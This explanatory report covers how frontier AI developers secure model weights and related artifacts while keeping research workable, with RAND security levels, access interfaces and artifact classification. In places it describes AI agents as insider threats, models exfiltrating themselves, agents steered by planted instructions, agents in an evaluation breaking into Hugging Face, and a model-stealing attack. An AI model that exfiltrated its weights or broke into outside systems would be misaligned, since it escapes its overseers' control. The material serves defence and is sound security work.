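# Secure research environments for frontier AI models: limiting access to weights while keeping research workable

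## What a secure research environment is for

A secure research environment is a set of systems and rules that lets researchers work on an AI model without letting them copy it. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time, need staff to train those models, test them for dangerous behaviour and study how they work inside. Nearly all of that work uses the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, so anyone who can read them can copy them.

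### Weights, checkpoints and copies

Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model predicts its training data well. In 2024, OpenAI described the resulting weights as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files", as quoted by The Decoder, a technology news site. As an example, a hypothetical model has 1 trillion weights and is a mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network. It has 100 layers, or successive stages of computation, and a hidden width of 16,384, meaning that each layer passes 16,384 numbers to the next for every token (a word or part of a word). At 1 byte per weight, the model takes up 1 terabyte (TB), which fits on a portable drive and takes about 13 minutes to transfer over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

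A training run also produces checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Engineers keep them so that a hardware failure does not erase weeks of computation, and researchers compare them to see when an ability or unwanted behavior first appeared. One model therefore has many files of weights, and a late checkpoint may be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model.

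A copied weight file is as good as the original because the same numbers, loaded into the same architecture, give the same model. The owner's file stays where it was, so nothing looks missing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the nonprofit research organisation RAND on which Google still bases its security levels, compares what it takes to make a frontier model with what it takes to run a stolen one. Making one takes data, algorithms and a great deal of computing; the study cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen one takes only computing power, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024, and the model's architecture, which a thief might infer from the weights.

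A thief can also remove any safeguards the developer trained into the model, which Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives as a reason for securing weights. Nobody can recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

### How researchers ordinarily work

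Without special controls, a researcher logs in to a machine in the company's cluster, opens a script or notebook, and loads a checkpoint from shared storage into the memory of several accelerator chips. (The example model needs at least six chips with 192 gigabytes each.) The researcher can then do almost anything with the model. The script can feed it text and read its answers, record its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer), overwrite some of the weights to see what breaks, or train the model further. Much of this is trial and error, with one line changed between runs.

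A script that can read a layer to study it can also write that layer to a disk or send it across a network. Anyone who can read the weight files, or run arbitrary code on a machine that has the weights loaded, therefore has raw weight access. Blocking access to the files while still allowing arbitrary code does very little to protect the weights.

RAND argued that companies can protect weights better because most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to the full weights, so a company can put a copy-resistant interface in front of them. A model's architecture is harder to guard, since many people need to know it and it is small enough for an engineer to remember. RAND's argument about access clearly holds for answering customers' questions, where only text has to come out, but it holds less clearly for research, because researchers often need to run experiments for which nobody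 has built an interface yet.

### Who might take the weights

Outside attackers are the familiar danger. RAND listed 38 ways of getting at weights, in nine categories, and found real-world precedents for the vast majority of them. An outsider usually has to start from a person or machine that already has access, so giving more people raw access lets an attacker choose from more targets and pick the most careless. The breach of LastPass, a password-manager company, began with a flaw in media software on one employee's personal computer, more than two years after a patch came out.

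Insiders can steal weights without breaking in. RAND's list of attacks includes bribery, extortion and planting a candidate in a job, and a disgruntled employee may act without outside encouragement. An insider with raw access can complete the theft alone, and opening a checkpoint looks much like ordinary work. The 32 experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but they disagreed sharply about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to perhaps the low tens; others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND judged, largely from the interviews, that more constrained interfaces would considerably ease the trade-off between security and access. How much those interfaces would slow research remains open.

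AI agents are the newest of the three. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as writing and running code, often with the permissions of the staff member who started it. If that person has raw weight access, so does the agent, which can work around the clock and in many copies at once. An attacker may also be able to steer the agent by planting instructions in a document it reads. The weights it can reach may even be its own. Google lists a model "exfiltrating itself" among the risks that security should address, and acknowledges that RAND did not design its framework for that case. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap refers to insiders "both human and AI".

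In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the evaluation organisation METR reported the next month. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. The agents targeted another company rather than OpenAI's weights, but the incident shows that a research cluster has to contain the models running inside it as well as keep people out.

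### RAND's five security levels

The protection an environment needs depends on the attacker. RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the most capable attacker a system at each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of RAND's measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers whose attacks have no particular target | Access controls, access logs, best-effort encryption |
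| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort | Weights on servers only, managed encryption keys, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist organisations and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces, authorization by several people, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can run over 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output rate, four independent layers |
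| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

SL3 is the first level that addresses insider threats, and RAND warned that insiders are among the biggest risks to a system built to SL2. SL3 is also the first level to include the copy-resistant interface. A secure research environment in the full sense therefore starts at SL3, and a company can have good security by ordinary corporate standards without having one.

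RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2. For the higher levels, their opinions ranged from the claim that SL3 measures would hold off every attacker to the claim that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. It offered its lists of measures as a starting point, not a standard, and cautioned that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. For example, a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server undoes much of the protection around the original.

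### What developers claim in late 2026

Google uses RAND's scale most directly. In April 2026 it recommended a level for each of several dangerous capabilities. For models that give serious help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, it recommends "Security level 2+", its own category, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals to SL2. Level 3 applies once a model has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 once a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities. Google presents these as minimums for the whole field and says that it may often exceed them, but this does not amount to claiming that it has reached a given level. It adopts RAND's goals but not the specific measures. Google also weighs security against innovation. For cyberattack capability, it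 argues that higher levels would probably hinder innovation too much to be worthwhile, partly because automated defences could reduce the harm from a stolen model.

Anthropic does not name a RAND security level for its own models. In its roadmap, as updated on October 19, 2026, it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, but says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The phrase "most attackers" is vague. In May 2025, Anthropic had removed sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the scope of ASL-3, its security standard for models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the rewritten policy of February 2026 as bringing insiders back into scope, and notes that SL4 appears in its recommendations for the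 industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists security measures but does not specify a RAND level. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access to them, limits the rate at which authorized staff can access model parameters through an interface, and restricts outbound traffic by default. Several of these measures belong to RAND's SL3, but matching measures do not establish that a system would stop the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. None of the three companies claims in these documents that its own system would.

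Anthropic has begun to test what it is like to work under much stricter protection. Its roadmap archive, *Previous goals*, records a February 2026 plan for a small "mock secure research environment" with isolated networks and physical controls. In May its staff were sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October they had built prototype environments, though without matching physical controls, and were running workloads in them to see how much the isolation reduced productivity.

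### OpenAI's account from 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) describes two requirements for the supercomputers on which the company trained its models. The infrastructure had to protect weights and algorithmic secrets from theft, and researchers needed "sufficient access to resources and the underlying compute infrastructure" to be productive. These requirements conflict because the weights are loaded on the same compute that researchers need to access.

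At the time, OpenAI mostly controlled who got in. An internal service called AccessManager routed each request for a sensitive resource to designated approvers. Access to storage that held weights needed more than one approval and lapsed after a set period. The network blocked outbound traffic except to destinations on a list, and some riskier jobs ran inside gVisor, software that puts an extra barrier between a program and the machine it runs on. OpenAI also said that exceptions were sometimes vital to research and that other controls had to compensate for them.

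These measures are sensible, and later designs keep most of them. But an approval system only controls who may open the files and for how long. Once a researcher has approval to read the storage, only the outbound block and the monitoring guard against that person taking a copy. By August 2026, OpenAI was redesigning its research environments so that one compromised job or supporting service could not, by itself, open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. It reported great cost and delays to frontier research, and many jobs involving Astra, its most capable model at the time, were still on hold.

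### From a terminal to the weights and back

Suppose a researcher wants to know what layer 40 of the example model computes while the model reads a 1,000-token document. An environment that combines the controls above with a few others would handle the request in this order.

1. The researcher signs in from a company-managed workstation with a hardware security key. The workstation never holds weights.
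2. An access service checks for a current grant that covers this model and this kind of work. The grant expires unless someone renews it.
3. The request goes to a mediated API, an interface that carries out a defined set of operations on the model and returns results while the weights stay on the server. "Record the activations at layer 40" is one such operation. The interface logs the request and counts it against a rate limit.
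4. If the experiment needs an operation that the interface lacks, the researcher submits code for automatic or human review before it runs (gated job submission), or works in an audited notebook, which records commands and outputs.
5. The request or the approved code enters the weight enclave, an isolated part of the network that holds the weights and runs only approved code. Before a machine there receives the key that decrypts the weights, it must supply attestation, cryptographic evidence of which code it is running.
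6. The job runs in a sandbox with no route to the internet. Monitoring software watches for odd behaviour, such as a process that reads every layer when the request named one. Decoys help here too: Anthropic planned in 2024 to plant fake model weights, which no honest job has any reason to touch.
7. The result comes back through egress control, a limit on where data may go and how fast. At 2 bytes per number the activations come to about 33 megabytes, roughly one thirty-thousandth of the weights, so a cap on size can let them pass and stop a full copy. RAND found its experts in heated dispute over such caps; some thought them extremely useful and others thought them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.
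8. If the researcher needs to take out a checkpoint, or an adapter (a small set of added weights trained in place of the full model), the request goes to multi-party approval, and two or more authorized people must consent before the file moves.

An AI agent working for the researcher takes the same path, using its own account with only the permissions the task requires.

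## Deciding which files and knowledge to protect

Every control between a researcher's terminal and the weights depends on first deciding which files are sensitive. A rule that two people must approve the export of a checkpoint doesn't protect a checkpoint that nobody has recognised as one. Developing a model also produces many other artifacts, from the training software's records to chat messages about why a run failed. The main question is whether a thief could use an artifact to rebuild or imitate the model. The next is how large it is, because a cap on outbound data can block the transfer of a terabyte but is no obstacle to sending a paragraph of text.

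### Files that contain the model

The final weights clearly need protection, and RAND's 2024 study focused on them as the "critical leverage point". Intermediate checkpoints are as large as the final weights, 1 TB each for the example model, and late ones need the same protection.

A checkpoint from before safety training deserves at least as much protection as the final weights. It hasn't learned to refuse requests, so a thief has no safeguards to remove. Companies also deliberately make "helpful-only" versions, which follow instructions without refusing, so that testers can see what the model can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a malicious evaluator who uses such a version to help with a cyberattack.

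Optimizer state is easier to overlook. The optimizer is the part of the training software that decides how far to move each weight at each step. Adam, a widely used one, keeps two running averages for every weight: one of its recent gradients (the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error) and one of their squares. Training usually also needs a more precise copy of the weights themselves, because many updates are too small to register in a 1-byte number. That makes three values of 4 bytes each:

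1 trillion parameters × 3 values × 4 bytes = 12 TB

The full training state is therefore 12 TB, twelve times the size of the copy that serves customers. Of that, 4 TB is the model itself, stored at higher precision. The other 8 TB can't be run as a model, but it lets a thief resume training exactly where the developer stopped. If engineers keep 20 such states from one run, they have to protect all 240 TB, because a thief needs only one state.

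Any copy of a model that runs should have the same protection as the original weights, even if it has been converted to another form. Engineers often compress a model to 4 bits per weight, which would shrink the example to 0.5 TB. Some schemes disguise the weights, so that someone can run the model without seeing the original numbers. One of these, TaylorMLP, replaces part of the weights with the coefficients of a mathematical series and deliberately slows the model by up to eight times. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on TaylorMLP that recovered the original parameters. This does not prove that every such scheme will fail, but Yang and colleagues also point out that a thief may not need the originals. The thief could compress the disguised copy to make it faster, or use its answers to train another model.

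A reward model can also contain an easily missed copy of another model's weights. Reward models score a model's answers during training, and the model learns to give answers that score well. Developers often build a reward model by replacing the last layer of an existing language model. If they started from the example model, the reward model is another file of about 1 TB containing nearly all of the example model's weights. A reward model built from a smaller, older model reveals much less, mainly what the developer considers a good answer.

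### By-products of training and research

A full set of gradients has one number per weight, or 2 TB per training step at 2 bytes each. A single set reveals little about the weights' values, but a thief who already had an early checkpoint could use a complete series of gradients, together with the optimizer's settings, to reproduce later checkpoints. Gradients from a very small network reveal more. A 2019 result showed that they can be enough to copy a two-layer network almost exactly, although the methods that followed from it do not scale to production language models. Few researchers need complete gradients outside the machines that compute them, so keeping them in the weight enclave hinders little research.

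An adapter for the example model might take up a few hundred megabytes. It works only with the model it was trained on, so it is nearly worthless to anyone without that model. But an adapter that adds a dangerous skill or removes refusals saves considerable work for someone who has already stolen the weights. Merging an adapter into the weights produces a new full checkpoint, which needs the same protection as any other.

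Activations from a single experiment take up little space, as with the 33 megabytes from layer 40, but large collections are more sensitive. Activations from just before and after a layer show what the layer does to its input, so someone with a large collection could use it to train an imitation of that layer. Activations can also reveal the text that produced them, so researchers should treat activations from confidential documents as confidential.

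File size is a poor guide to sensitivity, because the tools that interpretability researchers train on activations range from kilobytes to terabytes. A probe, which detects one property of the model's internal state, can be a single list of 16,384 numbers, which takes up 33 kilobytes. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into a large set of features that people may be able to interpret. With 16 features per unit of hidden width, it would have 262,144 features and about 8.6 billion parameters. That would take up 17 GB for one layer and 1.7 TB for all 100, which is more than the model itself.

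Neither tool is much use without the model's activations, but someone who has the model could use them to help locate and remove the behaviour that safety training added. Transcoders need more care because each one learns to predict a layer's output from its input, which makes it an approximate copy of part of the model. A set covering every layer is much closer to the weights than a probe is.

Training environments are the tasks, simulated computers and automatic graders that developers use to teach a model skills such as programming. A thief cannot rebuild the model from them but can use them to train a different model in the same skills. The environments also need protection against tampering, because an altered grader could do lasting damage even if no files were stolen. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, 2026), a first draft of requirements for RAND's highest security level,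 lists a model's inputs among the critical assets in its *Threat Model* chapter because attackers could use them to poison the model or give it a hidden backdoor.

### What a model's outputs give away

A model's answers can leak some of its weights, though the demonstrated leak is small. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, using only customer access. This layer turns the model's internal values into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The queries cost about $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. The recovered layers closely matched the real ones, apart from a mathematical transformation that the researchers could not undo. The researchers also learned the models' hidden widths, which were 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage.

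Carlini and colleagues recovered only the hidden widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting the complete final layer would cost up to $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but they did not extract it because they wanted to keep the weights secure.

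The attack relied on features of the interfaces that OpenAI and Google offered at the time. One returned the probabilities of likely next tokens, and another let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. After Carlini and colleagues privately reported the problem, both companies changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Possible defences included removing the score adjustment, forbidding both features in one query, adding noise to the results and limiting the number of queries. All of them make the interfaces less useful to legitimate users, such as developers who adjust scores to keep a model's output in a fixed format.

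This was the first extraction of precise information about a deployed language model's weights, but the researchers saw no obvious way to extract more than one layer and no immediate practical use for the layer they had. For the example model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the final layer would have about 1.6 billion weights and take up 1.6 gigabytes, less than 0.2% of the model.

The finding still matters for research interfaces, which often return more detail than public products. Charnock and colleagues warn that outside evaluators who receive log-probabilities could use them to work out a model's size and architecture. Staff researchers often know those facts already, so log-probabilities reveal less to them.

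Distillation is a stronger reason to protect outputs. It means training one model on another's answers so that it behaves similarly, and it requires no access to the original's weights. The RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) counts distillation from reasoning models among the innovations that helped the Chinese company DeepSeek compete with leading American models on several benchmarks. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of one model, but that figure excludes earlier experiments, and analysts put the company's spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. The case is good evidence that distillation works, but it does not establish that a copied model is cheap or that DeepSeek stole anything.

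Reasoning traces, the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering, are especially useful for distillation because they show the steps as well as the result. They are also small. At about 4 bytes per token, a trace of 10,000 tokens takes up 40 kilobytes, and a million of them take up 40 gigabytes, one twenty-fifth the size of the weights. Full output probabilities carry more information about each choice but take up far more space. With 100,000 possible tokens at 2 bytes each, every step produces 200 kilobytes, so a 10,000-token trace takes up 2 gigabytes.

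A single model answer reveals little, but a large, varied collection of answers is a risk. A research team can build such a collection faster than a customer who pays for every query, and the team may be using a helpful-only or unreleased version that customers can't access. A sensible policy restricts bulk collection but not ordinary samples.

### Know-how, and RAND's 2026 study of it

Code, hyperparameters and know-how are harder to classify because they have no single location. Hyperparameters are the settings of a training run, such as how quickly the weights change, and a full list may fit on a page. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues group these assets under "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. The term excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is public.

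Knowledge of training methods can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who obtained methods one year ahead of their own could save about two thirds of their training compute. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. But a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to use the method can benefit only by selling it to someone who has them.

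The study rests mainly on expert judgement. Twenty specialists took part in a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten working through the material in their own time. They rated how feasible each kind of attack was for attackers of different strengths and how well defences would work. The RAND team compared the two sets of ratings to find levels where the proposed defences were too weak or too strong. It also conducted eight interviews and reviewed published cases. Most participants came from security engineering, security leadership, hardware security and espionage, while one was listed under AI research and one under AI safety. The study is therefore much weaker evidence about how the defences would affect research than about how attackers work.

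The result was a catalogue of 44 attack vectors, of which 38 come from RAND's earlier list for weights. The six additions are:

- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- drawing secrets out of employees in seemingly innocent conversation
- former employees who take their knowledge with them
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets

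The first five can succeed without anyone copying a file. Participants considered human intelligence (the use of people as sources) the most serious category. They also judged that even amateurs could carry out several attacks, including those that use exposed passwords or badly configured systems.

Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but know-how cannot, because the same training recipe may exist as code on several laptops, in a design document, in a chat thread and in the memory of everyone who worked on it. Important secrets can also be easy to steal. Workshop participants pointed out that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. AI tools can expose know-how too. For example, a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may suggest code from a repository that its user has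 no permission to open.

For these reasons, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization their main defence, which means dividing knowledge into separate groups and giving people only the parts they need. They introduce it in stages across five insight security levels, which match the five levels of attacker RAND used for weights. They illustrate the levels with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe performs with different mixtures of data.

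With no protection, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 1, the company's systems have good basic security, but Chen can still open the other team's repository like any other employee. At level 2, she has to ask, and the team's leader sends her a summary that answers her question without revealing the recipe. Level 3 formalizes this process with code names for each compartment, separate confidentiality agreements and a log of every transfer between teams. At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, two people must approve the transfer, and a hidden mark in the copy identifies Chen as its recipient. At level 5, the two teams work in separate secure buildings, Chen does not know who is on the other team, and two people supervise the transfer of the summary on a storage device.

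Chen receives a summary at every level from the second up, so much of the reduction in what she sees comes from one fairly easy change. The later levels mostly make that change harder for a determined attacker to get around. The example also assumes that the summary answers her question. If it doesn't, she has to ask again, and at level 5 every round is slow.

Compartmentalization is sound in principle because a stolen account or recruited employee exposes less when each has access to less. But the support for it consists of expert agreement and an invented scenario, neither of which measures how many leaks it prevents or how much it delays research. The participants disagreed about whether the strictest measures are worthwhile. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that keeping staff inside one compartment is particularly hard in AI research because people often need to combine ideas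 from several areas. They take no position on which insights a company should protect.

### An inventory with four labels

The draft standard for SL5 offers a starting point for sorting all this. Under its *Security Architecture*, systems that need direct access to protected weights run inside weight enclaves, while other research takes place on a wider protected network with less strict rules. Adding a label for know-how and one for everyday material gives four:

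- **Enclave:** only approved code may read the file, and any copy that leaves needs multi-party approval.
- **Research network:** researchers may work with the file on protected company systems, with logs and limits on exports.
- **Need to know:** access is limited to named people or teams, wherever the information is.
- **Ordinary:** normal company confidentiality applies.

For the example model, a reasonable assignment looks like this.

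| Artifact | Approximate size | What a thief gains | Can the thief rebuild or imitate the model? | Suggested label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 1 TB | A working model | Rebuild | Enclave |
| Intermediate checkpoint | 1 TB each | A nearly finished model, if late in training | Rebuild | Enclave |
| Checkpoint from before safety training | 1 TB | A capable model that does not refuse | Rebuild | Enclave |
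| Full training state | 12 TB | The model and the means to resume training | Rebuild | Enclave |
| Gradients | 2 TB per step | Later checkpoints, given an earlier one | Rebuild, with a checkpoint | Enclave |
| Reward model | Up to 1 TB | The developer's standards, and possibly most of the model | Rebuild, if made from the same model | Enclave if made from the model; otherwise research network |
| Adapter | Hundreds of megabytes | A new behaviour for a model already stolen | Not alone | Research network |
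| Activations | 33 MB per layer for 1,000 tokens | Training data for imitation layers | Imitate parts, in bulk | Research network |
| Probes and sparse autoencoders | 33 KB to 17 GB per layer | A guide to a model already stolen | Not alone | Research network |
| Transcoders for every layer | Possibly over 1 TB | An approximate copy of part of the model | Imitate parts | Enclave |
| Training environments | Varies widely | Skills for the thief's own model | Imitate skills | Need to know |
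| Reasoning traces | 40 KB per 10,000 tokens | Material for distillation | Imitate, in bulk | Research network |
| Full output probabilities | 200 KB per token | Richer distillation material and some facts about the design | Imitate, in bulk | Research network |
| Code and hyperparameters | One page to many gigabytes | Methods for training similar models | Imitate, with enough compute | Need to know |
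| Written or spoken know-how | One sentence or more | Methods, and knowledge of what failed | Imitate, with enough compute | Need to know |
| Charts, averages and short samples | Kilobytes | Very little in most cases | No | Ordinary |

These labels are defaults. Most charts don't belong under "need to know", but one that reveals the key setting of a secret training recipe does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to assign controls to types of insight, because one insight usually exists in several forms and each form can leak in its own way. Files are easier to sort, since moving a checkpoint doesn't change what kind of file it is.

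### How classification goes wrong

A common mistake is to guard the final weights but not the other files that contain them. A company might keep the released model in an enclave but leave last month's training state in general storage and a reward model made from the same weights on a shared server. Less secure copies have contributed to ordinary data breaches, including ones at Uber and Heathrow Airport. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list old checkpoints, abandoned code repositories, chat logs and drafts of conference papers among the places where sensitive material collects at AI companies.

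Any file that a program derives from the weights should keep the enclave label until someone has established that it cannot be run as the model or used to help rebuild it. At insight level 4, RAND proposes operating-system software that automatically labels every copy or export of a sensitive file and blocks it from unapproved destinations.

If there is no way to remove labels, that rule leads to the opposite mistake: everything soon becomes secret, because every chart, test score and sample answer derives from the weights in some sense. Suppose 50 researchers each need to take 20 small results a day out of the research network, and two approvers must each spend three minutes on every result. The reviews would take 100 hours of staff time a day, the work of about 12 full-time employees, and most of that time would go to examining graphs. Approvers with that many requests will probably start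 to approve them without checking, including the occasional sensitive one.

Labelling everything secret also leaves people unsure what to be careful about. Researchers may not realise which technical details are protected and which they could publish, which is one reason casual conversation works so well for spies. A short list of named secrets is much easier to remember at a conference than a rule that covers all work.

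Labels also need expiry dates. Some technical advantages last only weeks before someone else discovers the same thing, while others last years. Once a competitor has published a training method, keeping it in a compartment only slows the company's own staff. An old checkpoint stays sensitive longer, because a model that is no longer the best may still be able to do serious harm.

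## Sorting research projects by the access they need

After a company labels its files, it has to decide how much access to them each research project gets. If every project gets the same access, they all get as much as the most demanding one needs. Setting access by project keeps more people away from the weights, but a project with too little access may fail or produce unreliable results. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, call the right amount "minimally sufficient access".

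### Levels of access and how to choose one

| Access | What the researcher can do | What the researcher could take |
|---|---|---|
| Text outputs | Send prompts and read answers | Answers for distillation |
| Output probabilities | See how likely the model rated each possible token | Richer distillation material and some facts about the design |
| Fine-tuning | Train an adapter, or the whole model, on the server | Answers from a version that no longer refuses |
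| Activations and gradients | Read or change intermediate values through fixed operations | Material for imitating layers, in bulk |
| Arbitrary code beside the weights | Run any program on a machine that has the model loaded | The weights, unless review and egress control prevent it |
| The files themselves | Copy the model to another machine | The weights |

Only the last two levels involve raw weight access. The levels don't always build on one another. For example, a study of activations may need no fine-tuning. For outside evaluators, Charnock and colleagues use a coarser scale of black-box, grey-box and white-box access, and pair each step up with more information about the model. That pairing makes sense because a researcher who can perform all the right operations can still misread the results without knowing the model's training history.

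A company can assign access in five steps:

1. Write down the result that would settle the question, and name the model it has to describe.
2. Check whether a less sensitive model would give the same answer. If it would, use that model.
3. List the operations the experiment needs, such as "score these 500 sentences" or "add this vector at layer 40", rather than the files that would be convenient to have.
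4. Grant the lowest level that supports those operations, only for the stage that needs them, with an expiry date.
5. If the project gets stuck, record the missing operation. When several projects lack the same one, add it to the mediated API instead of giving each of them code access.

### Bucknall and Trager's study

Bucknall and Trager divide access into five categories containing 19 forms. The first four categories are sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals and modifying them. The fifth, "meta", covers training data, snapshots from training, related models of different sizes, and information about the design. Inspecting and modifying are separate permissions. A researcher can set part of a model to zero and see how its behavior changes without seeing the original values, and can train a probe on activations without viewing them. An interface can therefore let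 researchers run quite intrusive experiments while returning very little data.

To find out what researchers actually use, Bucknall and Trager analysed 66 AI safety papers, which they collected in April 2023.

| Research area | Papers | In-house model | API | Open model | Several routes | Access the work relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models behave as intended) | 19 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | Fine-tuning, related models, information about the model |
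| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Mostly text outputs and related models |
| Interpretability | 25 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 | Reading and changing weights and activations |
| Robustness (resisting attacks and unfamiliar inputs) | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Probabilities, fine-tuning, gradients |

These counts show the access researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Researchers whose employer holds the weights have little reason to check whether an interface would be enough.

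Of the 12 researchers interviewed, seven said that access helped decide which projects they pursued. All seven worked at universities. Evaluators said they still had plenty of useful work to do with text outputs alone. One researcher said that for interpretability "you'd need everything", but that an API might be enough in future. Another thought it was possible to map where a model carries out a task without seeing the exact numbers.

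Missing information caused errors too. One published paper attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, but the author later learned that the model had received no such training. Company staff usually know how a model was trained, but strict compartmentalization of training methods could lead them to make the same mistake.

The study is three years old and concerns outside researchers. At the time, limited access to large models wasn't holding interpretability research back, because most of it used toy models, some with a single layer. By 2026, Anthropic was using interpretability to assess Claude Mythos 5, one of its frontier models.

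### What makes a result valid

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines which conclusions a researcher can justify with a closed model, which takes in text and returns only text. A closed model is enough to show that some system can do a task, or to produce an answer people can check, such as a mathematical proof.

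Measuring how well a model performs is harder, because the provider may change the model without notice. Scores on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. When researchers compare models, hidden instructions, filters or search tools may also cause the differences they find.

Some questions also require the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. For example, a researcher can test a model's grasp of the physical world with a sentence about a camper who has no pillow and fills an old sweater with something. The test is whether the model assigns "leaves" a higher probability than "water". The researcher needs the probabilities because neither word may be the model's first choice, and asking it to pick the better sentence tests a different skill. Michaelov and colleagues consider closed models insufficient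 for research into a model's internal mechanisms. Even downloadable weights are sometimes not enough, because the question also requires training data or code.

A company can fix most of these problems for its own researchers without giving them the weight files. It can keep the model at an exact version, turn off filters and hidden instructions, and return full probabilities. Mechanistic work is harder to support because a valid result depends on which internal operations the interface offers.

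### Redwood's estimate

Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* (2025) estimates how much work at frontier companies needs access to the weights. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. Tinker lets users write their own training methods while the model stays on the provider's servers.

The author's "informed guess" is that 90% of the researchers at frontier developers whose work involves fine-tuning run scripts on machines with access to weights. The author also finds it plausible that most research and engineering at these companies, perhaps the vast majority, could do without weight access to powerful models. The article sorts the work roughly as follows:

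- Most research on reinforcement learning, new training environments and the effect of training on a model's personality could use an interface like Tinker.
- Pre-training (the first and longest stage of training), new optimizers and performance engineering need closer access, but usually only to small models or early checkpoints.
- Quantization might fit that group too, but may need the final model.
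- Interpretability is the main exception, because it needs detailed access to frontier models.

These are informed guesses. The article reports no survey of researchers or count of projects, and Redwood is not a frontier developer. Redwood also had early access to Tinker in exchange for bug reports and the use of its name in the launch announcement. The 90% figure describes how people work rather than what their work requires. Still, the case for sorting projects doesn't depend on the exact share. As the author points out, even if 10% of researchers still needed direct access, the company could focus on them.

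### When small models and early checkpoints mislead

A small model is cheap to experiment on and does less harm than a frontier model if someone steals it. An early checkpoint is useful for engineering tests because it has the same size and structure as the finished model but little of its ability. A thief would still learn the architecture from it. The company also has to decide at what point in training a checkpoint becomes dangerous.

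An open model can't substitute for a frontier model if it lacks the ability under study. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees studied how models keep track of variables, such as names that stand for other words. The largest models did this easily, but open models struggled, so the researcher doubted that the open models' internal mechanisms were worth studying. Seven of the 12 interviewees mentioned abilities that appear only in larger models.

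Some effects found in small models shrink as the models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 optimizers and reports that the best alternatives' advantage over AdamW, a standard choice, fell to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. The optimizers' rankings also often changed during training. The example model is more than 800 times larger than the largest model in that comparison, so Redwood's suggestion that optimizer research can use small models needs to be checked at larger scale.

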